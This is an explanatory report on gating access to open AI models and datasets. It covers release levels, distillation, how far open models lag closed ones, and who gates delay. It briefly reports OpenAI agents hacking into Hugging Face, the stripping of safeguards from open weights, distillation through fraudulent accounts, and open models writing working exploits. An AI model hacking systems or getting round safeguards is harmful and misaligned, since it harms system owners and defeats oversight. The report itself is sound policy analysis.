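# Gating access to open AI models and datasets to slow replication: accessibility against deterrence

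## What is gated, and what does slowing replication mean?

Gating an AI model or dataset means making people meet a condition, or wait, before they can get it. The condition may be as light as clicking to accept a licence or as heavy as proving identity and membership of an approved institution. Developers do this because anyone can copy a published file, and the developer can't recall those copies. A well-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. However, gates hinder students, small companies and researchers in poorer countries along with the people the developer wanted to stop. Whether a gate is worth this harm depends on what it restricts and which kind of copying it slows.

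### What a model is made of

A model consists of separate components, and a developer can publish some and withhold others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what each component lets a person do.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, which the model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are useless without the architecture, the code that specifies the model's structure. With both, anyone can run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on new data to change its behaviour) for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. They also need inference code, the program that runs the finished model, but a competent programmer or a chatbot can write it. Anyone who has the weights can therefore use the model's capabilities and remove the safeguards that the developer added.

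With the training code, the training data and enough computers, a person can train the model again from scratch. Researchers also use the data to look for the source of a model's biases, or to check whether the model was trained on the questions used to test it. *Who gets to understand AI*, from Ai2, an American non-profit institute that publishes its models complete, argues that outsiders need data, code and intermediate snapshots of the weights before they can test a developer's safety claims. Seger and colleagues list "tacit knowledge", the know-how of the engineers, as a separate component. Some of it is never written down, so restricting downloads does not control who has it.

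Outputs are the text or images that a model returns, and most people want nothing else from it. But outputs can also be used to train another model, a practice called distillation. *Open and Shut*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the example of Ai2's Olmo, which is among the most openly documented language models. Olmo learned some of its harder reasoning from text generated by GPT-4, whose weights have never been public.

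### Copying and reproducing

Replication covers two different acts. The first, copying, produces an exact duplicate of the released file and costs almost nothing. Seger and colleagues put most weight files in 2023 at under 256 gigabytes. Some are now several times larger, but the disk space to store them is still an ordinary purchase.

Reproduction means building a comparable capability anew, through independent training or distillation. It takes money, skill and computers, and produces a different set of weights that may perform just as well. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training a frontier model cost $10–100 million in computing. They also noted that the price of catching up falls fast. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, but by September 2022 an equally strong model was in theory available for $450,000.

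A gate can slow one of these acts without slowing the other. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers gives outsiders no file to copy, but a determined customer can still train a model on its outputs. If a company publishes the weights and withholds the training recipe, retraining the model from scratch stays hard, but nobody who has the file needs to do it. This distinction already shapes policy demands. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that the United States should ban "industrial-scale distillation", while insisting that he was not calling for a ban on open-weight models. A ban on distillation would restrict one route to reproduction and leave copying unrestricted.

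### From hosted access to full openness

AI models can be released at several levels between fully closed and fully open, though people often speak of only "open" and "closed" models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems with every component public. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses a similar scale with seven levels. Neither scale has a separate level for gated download, the most important level for this subject, but *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) includes one.

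Four current models illustrate the range of access. Anthropic's Claude is available only as hosted access, running on computers that the company oversees. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has open weights, which users can run on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts the two and quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who compares an open-weight model to a helper you take home. K2 Horizon, a family of six models that the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released in September 2026, is fully open. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, IFM published the weights, data, code and intermediate snapshots so that others can retrace the training. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, is a gated download. Its page on the hosting platform Hugging Face,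 Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, requires visitors to log in, accept a licence and a use policy, and share their email address and username before they can access the files.

| Form of release | Example | Who can copy the file | Routes to reproducing the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Claude | Nobody, short of a leak or theft | Distillation from outputs |
| Gated download | Apertus 1.5 | Everyone who passes the gate, and anyone to whom they hand the file | Distillation; for Apertus also retraining, because the data and recipes are public |
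| Open weights | Kimi K3 | Everyone | Distillation, or independent training with only part of the recipe |
| Full openness | K2 Horizon | Everyone | Retraining from published data and code, for those with the computers |

Apertus does not fit well on a single scale from closed to open. Its developers call it fully open, and all its components are released, but access is gated, and Solaiman holds that fully open systems "cannot be gated". The scale combines how much a developer releases with who can receive it, which are separate choices.

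The phrase "open source" is even harder to apply. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a version for AI that requires freedom to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", plus the code, the parameters and detailed information about the training data. Its older software definition, explained in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, rules out licences that discriminate against any person or group. A model that only approved institutions or the citizens of certain countries may download meets neither definition. It is less clear whether a model fails if anyone can download it after filling in a form, although a compulsory use policy seems to conflict with "any purpose". Not everyone accepts the Initiative's authority here. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) calls the meaning of open source AI unresolved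 and finds that the new definition did not gain support. "Open-weight" is the safer term for a model whose weights the public can download.

Public weights can also be inaccessible for reasons unrelated to gating. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish what is available from what is accessible. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. Nobody imposed that cost as a condition of access, but it holds back a poor university far more than any access form does, and it also holds back a lone criminal.

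### Three families of gate, three ways to deter

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that a developer must decide who may have each component and for what purposes, and that these decisions can change over time. Gates fall into three groups along roughly these lines.

Access prerequisites apply to the person, who may have to accept a licence, prove their identity, or belong to a listed institution. Dataset restrictions apply to the training data. A developer may publish a model but keep its data private, share a dataset only with vetted researchers, or remove sensitive material before sharing the data. Staged release spreads access over time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release, explains that the company released a version with 124 million parameters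 in February and one with 774 million in August, using what it learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones. Developers have since staged releases by means other than model size. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two forms, in which the developer either offers hosted access before releasing the weights or gradually expands a small group of selected users.

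None of these measures makes replication impossible, but they can deter it in three ways. First, they delay it. A form takes minutes, a reviewer may take weeks, and a release stage can last months. Second, they burden the people they keep out, who must train their own model, distil one or settle for something worse. Third, they make users traceable, which deters people who get access but would rather not be identified. This effect is strongest under hosted access, where the provider can monitor what users do. After finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them.

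Developers lose most of their ability to trace a file once it has been downloaded. Solaiman judged gates on downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because the developer cannot see whether an approved user passes the weights on, but she still counted them as a barrier. Some engineers want to control access after the download too. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving computer proves that it meets the model builder's conditions. The builder can also withdraw access later. This is a developer preview, and OPAQUE points to research on physical attacks against the chips it relies on. The scheme does not help with models whose weights are already public.

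### What gates are for

Slowing replication is a means to different ends for those who restrict access, and states have a motive of their own. Solaiman found that developers withheld training code and settings because of competition, intellectual property and misuse, and withheld data because of intellectual property, consent and privacy.

Developers talk most about preventing misuse, which means keeping a capability from fraudsters, hackers or would-be makers of weapons. Holding back a rival state is a matter for governments. Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026), a newsletter from August, reported with alarm that Washington was weighing trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open weights. Revenue is also a strong motive. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of usage, measured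 by the volume of text they process, but 4% of revenue. The remaining aim is to protect the people described in the data, such as medical patients or speakers in a small language community, who may have agreed to one use of their records or recordings and not to others.

A gate that serves one of these aims can be useless for another. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs. The first term was a sensible way to protect Meta's business, because few companies are that large, they are easy to identify, and they have a lot to lose in court. The licence did almost nothing to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues point out that breaches are hard to track once a model is free to download, and that someone planning serious harm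 will not worry about breach of contract.

### Marginal risk

A gate that keeps a dangerous model from someone prevents harm only if that person cannot get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a method based on marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and older technologies, including web search, already allow. The marginal risk of a release is H(with the release) − H(without it), where H is the expected harm given everything else that attackers and defenders have.

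Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely actors, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. When they checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps, six were incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

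Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software security holes automatically, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders had them too, and nobody had documented criminals succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned open model let unskilled people make them of a chosen person on a laptop, and victims had come forward. The security judgment dates from February 2024 and should not be assumed to hold today. CBS News reports that in 2026 OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work. Attackers and defenders both have more capable tools than when the original analysis was done, so it needs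 to be redone.

The answer also depends on what the gated model is compared with. For a developer deciding whether to gate a model, the useful comparison is between that model with the gate and without it. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since the safeguards on hosted models fail too. OpenAI chose a different baseline before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with the open and closed models already available. On one test of biological know-how, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. Because these substitutes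 scored so similarly, gating gpt-oss would have withheld little of the capability that the test measures.

Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that small increments add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so if each of twenty releases raises expected harm by 2% over the one before, the total rises by almost half without any single developer having done anything alarming. A comparison on release day can also miss what happens when others later fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to test again after any material change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

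Marginal risk is also a more useful measure for some aims of gating than for others. The availability of similar models weakens the case for gating a model against misuse or a rival state, because one capable model can substitute for another. The availability of similar datasets hardly weakens the case for gating a dataset to protect the people it describes. If one hospital's patient records are released, the harm to those patients is no smaller because another hospital's records are already freely available.

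## How fast are models copied and matched when nothing stands in the way?

Anyone can download a published model within a day or two. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and a day and a half over a 100-megabit home line. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that roughly three quarters of downloads were of much smaller models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which take minutes to download.

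Open models are copied in very large numbers, though nobody can count the copies exactly. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than five million a day. Lambert and Brand count every request to the file server, so automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly inflate the figure. The figure also leaves out copies made after a download, as when a company downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines.

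As with Llama 3.1 405B, getting the hardware to run Kimi K3 is harder than downloading the model. It needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and more for a busy service. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes the model as open but says most of those who have it can't run it.

Without a gate, models can be copied almost immediately, so any wait that a gate imposes slows copying. The time needed to reproduce a model is harder to estimate because it ranges from half an hour to two years, depending on what the replicator already has.

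### What a replicator needs

Replicating a model can require weights to start from, training data, a published method, another model's outputs to learn from, computing power and skill. No route to replication requires all six, and the missing item that causes the delay depends on the route.

| Route | What it requires | What usually holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file and running it | The weights, computing power to run them, modest skill | Computing power, for the largest models |
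| Fine-tuning an open model | A strong base model, a small dataset for the skill in question, a known method | The dataset, or the lack of a good enough base |
| Distillation | A base model, many outputs from a stronger model, moderate computing power | Access to the outputs |
| Independent training | A very large dataset, a method, a great deal of computing power, an experienced team | Computing power, then skill |

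Gating slows replication only if it withholds something the replicator can't easily get elsewhere. Hiding the training data does little to slow a team that has no computers to train on. A published method can be enough for a well-equipped team, as outside groups showed when they rebuilt the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3.

### GPT-3 and its successors

The most detailed study of reproduction is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). It examines GPT-3 and eight similar language models. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered it only through hosted access. Outsiders had reproduced GPT-2 within months of its announcement, but GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger.

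DeepMind, a rich and expert rival, had a better model for its own use, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Everyone else waited 23 months for weights as good as GPT-3's, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, and even then Meta had to approve each request. OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 on purpose. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, had also set out to replicate it but had not managed to by the time of the study.

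Cottier estimated what the two models cost in computing, with wide margins of error:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including failed runs and experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because the processors Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Published know-how and free software also made replication easier. The full cost, shown in the second row, matters more for estimating how long a capability will stay scarce, because a replicator has to pay for mistakes as well as the successful run. For both models, the full cost was three to four times that of the final run.

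Money can partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that only the world's top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for computing. By the same estimate, four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have done it with about $10 million, because they could have afforded more failed attempts.

Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise, and data barely mattered. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost an estimated $660,000, and a typical project spent about 31 times as much on computing. Google and DeepMind already had the computers, engineers and data, but in Cottier's account they had not realised that a model of this kind would be so useful. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its successors more than any other factor, including donated computing power and open-source training tools. Cottier guessed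 that if OpenAI had published nothing, nobody else would have made the discovery for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

Gating is less effective against a developer's best-equipped rivals, because announcing a striking result already gives them what they were missing, even if the files are locked up. It still works against groups without a large computing cluster, which would not have trained their own GPT-3 anyway. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built an equivalent alone in the two years after GPT-3 appeared.

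Obtaining a model like GPT-3 became far cheaper once equivalent weights were public. In 2022 the BigScience research project released BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download for free. Cottier estimated that one very good computer science graduate could get it running within three months, and that a day's computing would then cost $240 and produce 150 million words. Hundreds to thousands of people had the means to do this, whereas perhaps a dozen organisations could have trained the model.

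### The cheap reasoning models of 2025

In early 2025, several groups seemed to show that reproducing a reasoning model had become almost free. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced this type of model with o1-preview in September 2024. By the end of January, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues had published *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), which described a reasoning model they had trained in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. That is about seven processor-hours, or a few tens of dollars at cloud prices.

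They trained the model on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a worked chain of reasoning and an answer from one of Google's Gemini models. They selected these examples from a pool of about 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and found that training on the whole pool brought no substantial improvement. The finished model solved 57% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 45% for o1-preview. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 60%, compared with 73% for o1-preview.

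A Berkeley group called NovaSky had released a similar model, Sky-T1, a few weeks earlier. Training it took 17,000 examples and 19 hours on eight H100s, and cost about $450. The examples came from an open-weight reasoning model, so no hosted provider could have refused to supply them.

Those prices exclude the training of the base model, which gave both models nearly all their ability. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained on a vast quantity of text at its own expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-14B, took 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Even at their theoretical top speed, the processors that trained s1 could have performed only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 26 minutes, less than a sixty-thousandth as many. The fine-tuning taught the base model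 to reason at greater length with mathematics that it already knew and could not have learned from a thousand examples.

The figures from GPT-3 and s1 are therefore compatible. Independent training was still expensive in 2025, but the last step had become cheap for people who had a strong base model and a ready supply of worked examples. Such people are now very common. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of newly published fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Gating one specialised model does little to slow replication if its base model is already public and the fine-tuning takes half an hour. Gating the base model would have made a real difference, but only before its release.

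### What distillation can do

The s1 project, with its thousand Gemini answers, was a small case of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger teacher model. Distillation saves computing power because the teacher's developer has already found good ways of answering, often through long rounds of trial and error. What the student learns depends on which questions its own developer asked, and a small student may be unable to reproduce everything in the answers. It also gets no direct access to any of the teacher's knowledge that those questions didn't cover.

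Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells hosted access to Claude, describes distillation as much more efficient than training from scratch. In its July 2026 statement on open-weight models, it argued that distillation lets Chinese developers build far better models than their chip supply would normally allow, and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. It does not think distillation can help them catch up fully or pull ahead. That limit is plausible because developers can only start distilling a published model after its release, when its original developer is usually already working on the next one.

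Evidence on the scale of the practice comes mostly from the companies that complain about it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is far more than the thousand examples used to train s1, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the resulting models.

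Claims about particular models are weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. They had not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. It is also unclear whether distillation is illegal. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news article, reports that developers complain that distillation breaks their terms of service but avoid claiming copyright infringement, because the law on ownership is unsettled.

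Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and that the gap between Chinese and Western models might grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. If it does, distillation was probably helping Chinese companies keep up. However, the United States also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap would not show which of the two measures caused it. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they relied on distillation.

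### How far behind are open models now?

The best current guide to how fast models are reproduced is the lag between the strongest closed models and the strongest open-weight ones. It combines the effects of every route in one number: independent training, distillation and what developers learn from each other's papers.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days the major open-weight models trailed closed ones, as of 3 December. For each model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days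 behind on 1 December. Earlier releases were in the same range: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both figures are correct, because the lag drops when a new open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Figures taken on release days therefore make open models look best.

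Epoch AI measures how far the best open-weight model lags behind closed models, averaged over every day in a period. The average lag was four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The calculation uses an index that pools many benchmarks, and it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was six months.

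Measuring models by task length gives a similar answer. METR, a research non-profit, rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla used this data in September to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla also calculated that open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. At those rates, open models would have caught up in about eleven months, but by November there was talk of the gap widening, so a steady trend in either direction is a poor basis for planning.

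The true lag may be longer than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, finds open models very far behind closed ones on a few tests of unfamiliar problems. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, which no public comparison includes.

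The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis uses a composite score and rescales the results for each period because old tests become too easy. On that score, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, only when Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind the best closed model of its day.

The lag is even longer for people without a rack of expensive processors. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

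### The lag in a dangerous skill

A developer that gates a model because of one dangerous ability needs to know how far behind open models are in that ability. General benchmarks can overstate or understate that gap. Most of the evidence is about hacking, which government institutes test closely.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports mid-2026 tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models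 from most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on the short tasks but was still within the earlier range on the network attack. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether the model stopped making progress because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, six months earlier, but its hacking ability similar to that of a model from February, four months earlier. A developer who relied on the general figure would have overestimated the time available by half. In October, Epoch AI put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking, compared with the four months it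 had found for general ability in the spring. The models, tests and dates all differ, so these results do not show whether hacking skill spreads faster or slower than general skill, but they do show that the general lag can be wrong by two or three months as an estimate of the hacking lag, which is a lot when the general lag is only four to six months.

Average lags, measured in months, also hide cases where one model can do something that another cannot. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. Another open-weight model soon became dangerous in practice. By late October, Epoch AI had found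 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

These measurements also cover only closed models that open ones have already matched, and give the age of those models. A developer deciding on a gate wants to know when open models will match the closed model it has just built. In April 2026, two closed models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns against treating the four-to-seven-month lag as a prediction of when open models will make the same jump.

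### How much time a gate can buy

Suppose that a developer finishes a model in January and puts a gate on the weights. Another developer publishes an equally capable model, with no gate, N months later. From then on, anyone who can run the second model has no need of the first. If the gate would hold against a particular person for G months, the delay it causes that person is the smaller of the two:

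delay = min(G, N)

If others need four months to match a model without access to it (N), a gate delays them by four months, whether it would have held for one year or ten. If somebody leaks the weights after one month, the delay is one month. Making the gate stricter helps only while the time it would hold (G) is less than N.

A model can already be matched when it is released. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on the index that Raschka used, had been available for 27 days. To the extent that the index measures what a person wants from a model, gating Ergo would not have delayed anyone able to run Kimi. Gating Kimi K3.1 Pro would have achieved more, since no other open-weight model had matched it by 3 December.

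The wait for a substitute depends on who wants the model and why. Someone with only a consumer graphics card may wait up to a year for a substitute that fits on it, and someone who wants help with hacking has to wait for an open model that is good at hacking. Gating can also lengthen the wait slightly if rivals would have used the withheld weights or outputs to build the substitute. Cottier's history of GPT-3 suggests that this effect is small for the strongest rivals, who mainly needed to learn that such a model was possible.

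## Whom does a gate delay?

The same gate might delay a hospital's security team for a year and a foreign intelligence agency for a week. A gate that mostly delays defenders can leave people less safe than no gate would. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for AI models that help with both attack and defence. Its numbers are illustrative, but its formulas show what must be true of attackers and defenders for a gate to help.

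### Three groups and four policies

Commey sorts the people who might use such an AI model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may respond to a developer's refusal by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through a middleman or using a comparable model from abroad. Opportunistic misusers use what is easy to get, so their number grows as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many separate software maintainers, companies and public bodies that could use the model to find and fix weaknesses. Commey counts their variety as a separate benefit, because extra maintainers look after different programs in different languages, which one security team would never reach by running more copies of the same tool.

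The developer has already trained the model and chooses one of four policies:

- Controlled access: the developer hosts the model or gates it indefinitely.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once with default safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests.
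- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from published weights, so these adversaries gain equally from both open policies. The controlled access category combines hosted access with gated downloads. This makes gated downloads look better than they are, because the developer can't withdraw them.

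### What release adds to each group

If the developer keeps the model behind a gate, each group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year (λ_S for sophisticated adversaries, λ_D for defenders). This rate combines all the routes open to the group, including other developers' releases. The average wait is 1/λ years. At Commey's baseline values of λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43.

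Commey also assumes that the chance of finding a substitute in the next week stays the same however long the search has already lasted. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the capability is worth q to the group, three steps give the amount that release adds:

1. With the gate, the group has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so its expected capability is q(1 − e^(−λt)).
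2. With immediate release, the group has the model for certain, so its capability is q.
3. The difference is q·e^(−λt).

Release therefore makes the most difference to the people who were least likely to find a substitute. The table applies the formula to three of Commey's cases after one year.

| Case | λ_S | λ_D | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equally useful to both (q = 1) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
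| Defenders find substitutes faster (q = 1) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Five times as useful to adversaries | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

At the baseline rates, release adds more to defenders because the gate delayed them longer. With λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, it adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. In the last case, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast but still gain more from release because the model is so much more useful to them. The baseline result is also sensitive to usefulness. In the full simulation, Commey sets usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, and the gains after a year become nearly equal, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

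Release may be a mistake even where defenders gain more from it than adversaries do. In the baseline case, adversaries gain 0.39 and defenders gain 0.50, but adversaries could do more harm with their gain than defenders prevent with theirs.

It's hard to say which case is closest to reality. Commey suggests that adversaries may find substitutes faster because they have stronger incentives or are better at getting round restrictions. Law-abiding defenders, such as hospitals, also can't use stolen weights. But Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that defenders are sometimes large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may well make a discovery before any attacker does. A single λ_D has to cover both these companies and volunteers who maintain free software libraries in their spare time.

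The model also treats the two groups' searches as independent. That assumption suits theft or distillation, but a very common substitute is another developer's open-weight model, which attackers and defenders can both download on the day it comes out. The groups then differ in who can run it and how soon. AISI found that open models trail on hacking by four to seven months. If both groups waited that long on average, λ would be between 1.7 and 3, and after a year release would add only 0.05 to 0.18 to either group. Commey warns against taking λ directly from such figures, because the gap between two release dates is not the time a particular actor needs to get a substitute working.

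Some states may already have an equivalent model. A gate wouldn't hold them back, but it may still deprive defenders of the model. In that case, Commey would justify the gate only by the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents.

### The people with the fewest substitutes

Opportunistic misusers make little effort to find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so e^(−λt) is close to one and release adds nearly the full value of the model. Gates have their greatest effect on this group. In Commey's baseline, opportunistic misuse reduces welfare by 0.62 units a year when the weights are public and minimally restricted. Default safeguards, though removable, deter 62% of this misuse, which leaves a loss of 0.24. Controlled access leaves 4%, or about 0.02. Commey assumed these percentages rather than measuring them.

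Past attacks suggest that few such people could build their own model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch. Opportunists therefore have a λ near zero until somebody publishes a comparable model, which currently takes a few months.

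Shevlane and Dafoe reached a similar conclusion by asking whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They argued that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the published work but unable to produce it themselves. Different people are in that zone for different parts of a release. A new scientific idea matters most to skilled groups that had almost reached it. Code matters more to less skilled groups, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who could not afford the training, so a gate on weights mainly stops people who are short of money, including poor universities as well as petty criminals.

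They also warned against judging a release only by the most capable attackers. A state running a disinformation campaign might manage without the published research, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and fewer computers. This is a good reply to the common argument that gates are pointless because a determined government will get the technology anyway.

A developer must decide whom it is worried about before it can estimate anyone's λ, and many developers leave this vague. The threat-actor taxonomy includes a survey of the twelve frontier developers with published safety policies. For hacking, the start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe nobody for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open weights, mostly haven't published such descriptions.

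The taxonomy rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has several months and less than $1,000. Another is a five-person criminal group that has more AI skill than the researcher and at least $50,000, but knows little about its target and plans for no more than a week.

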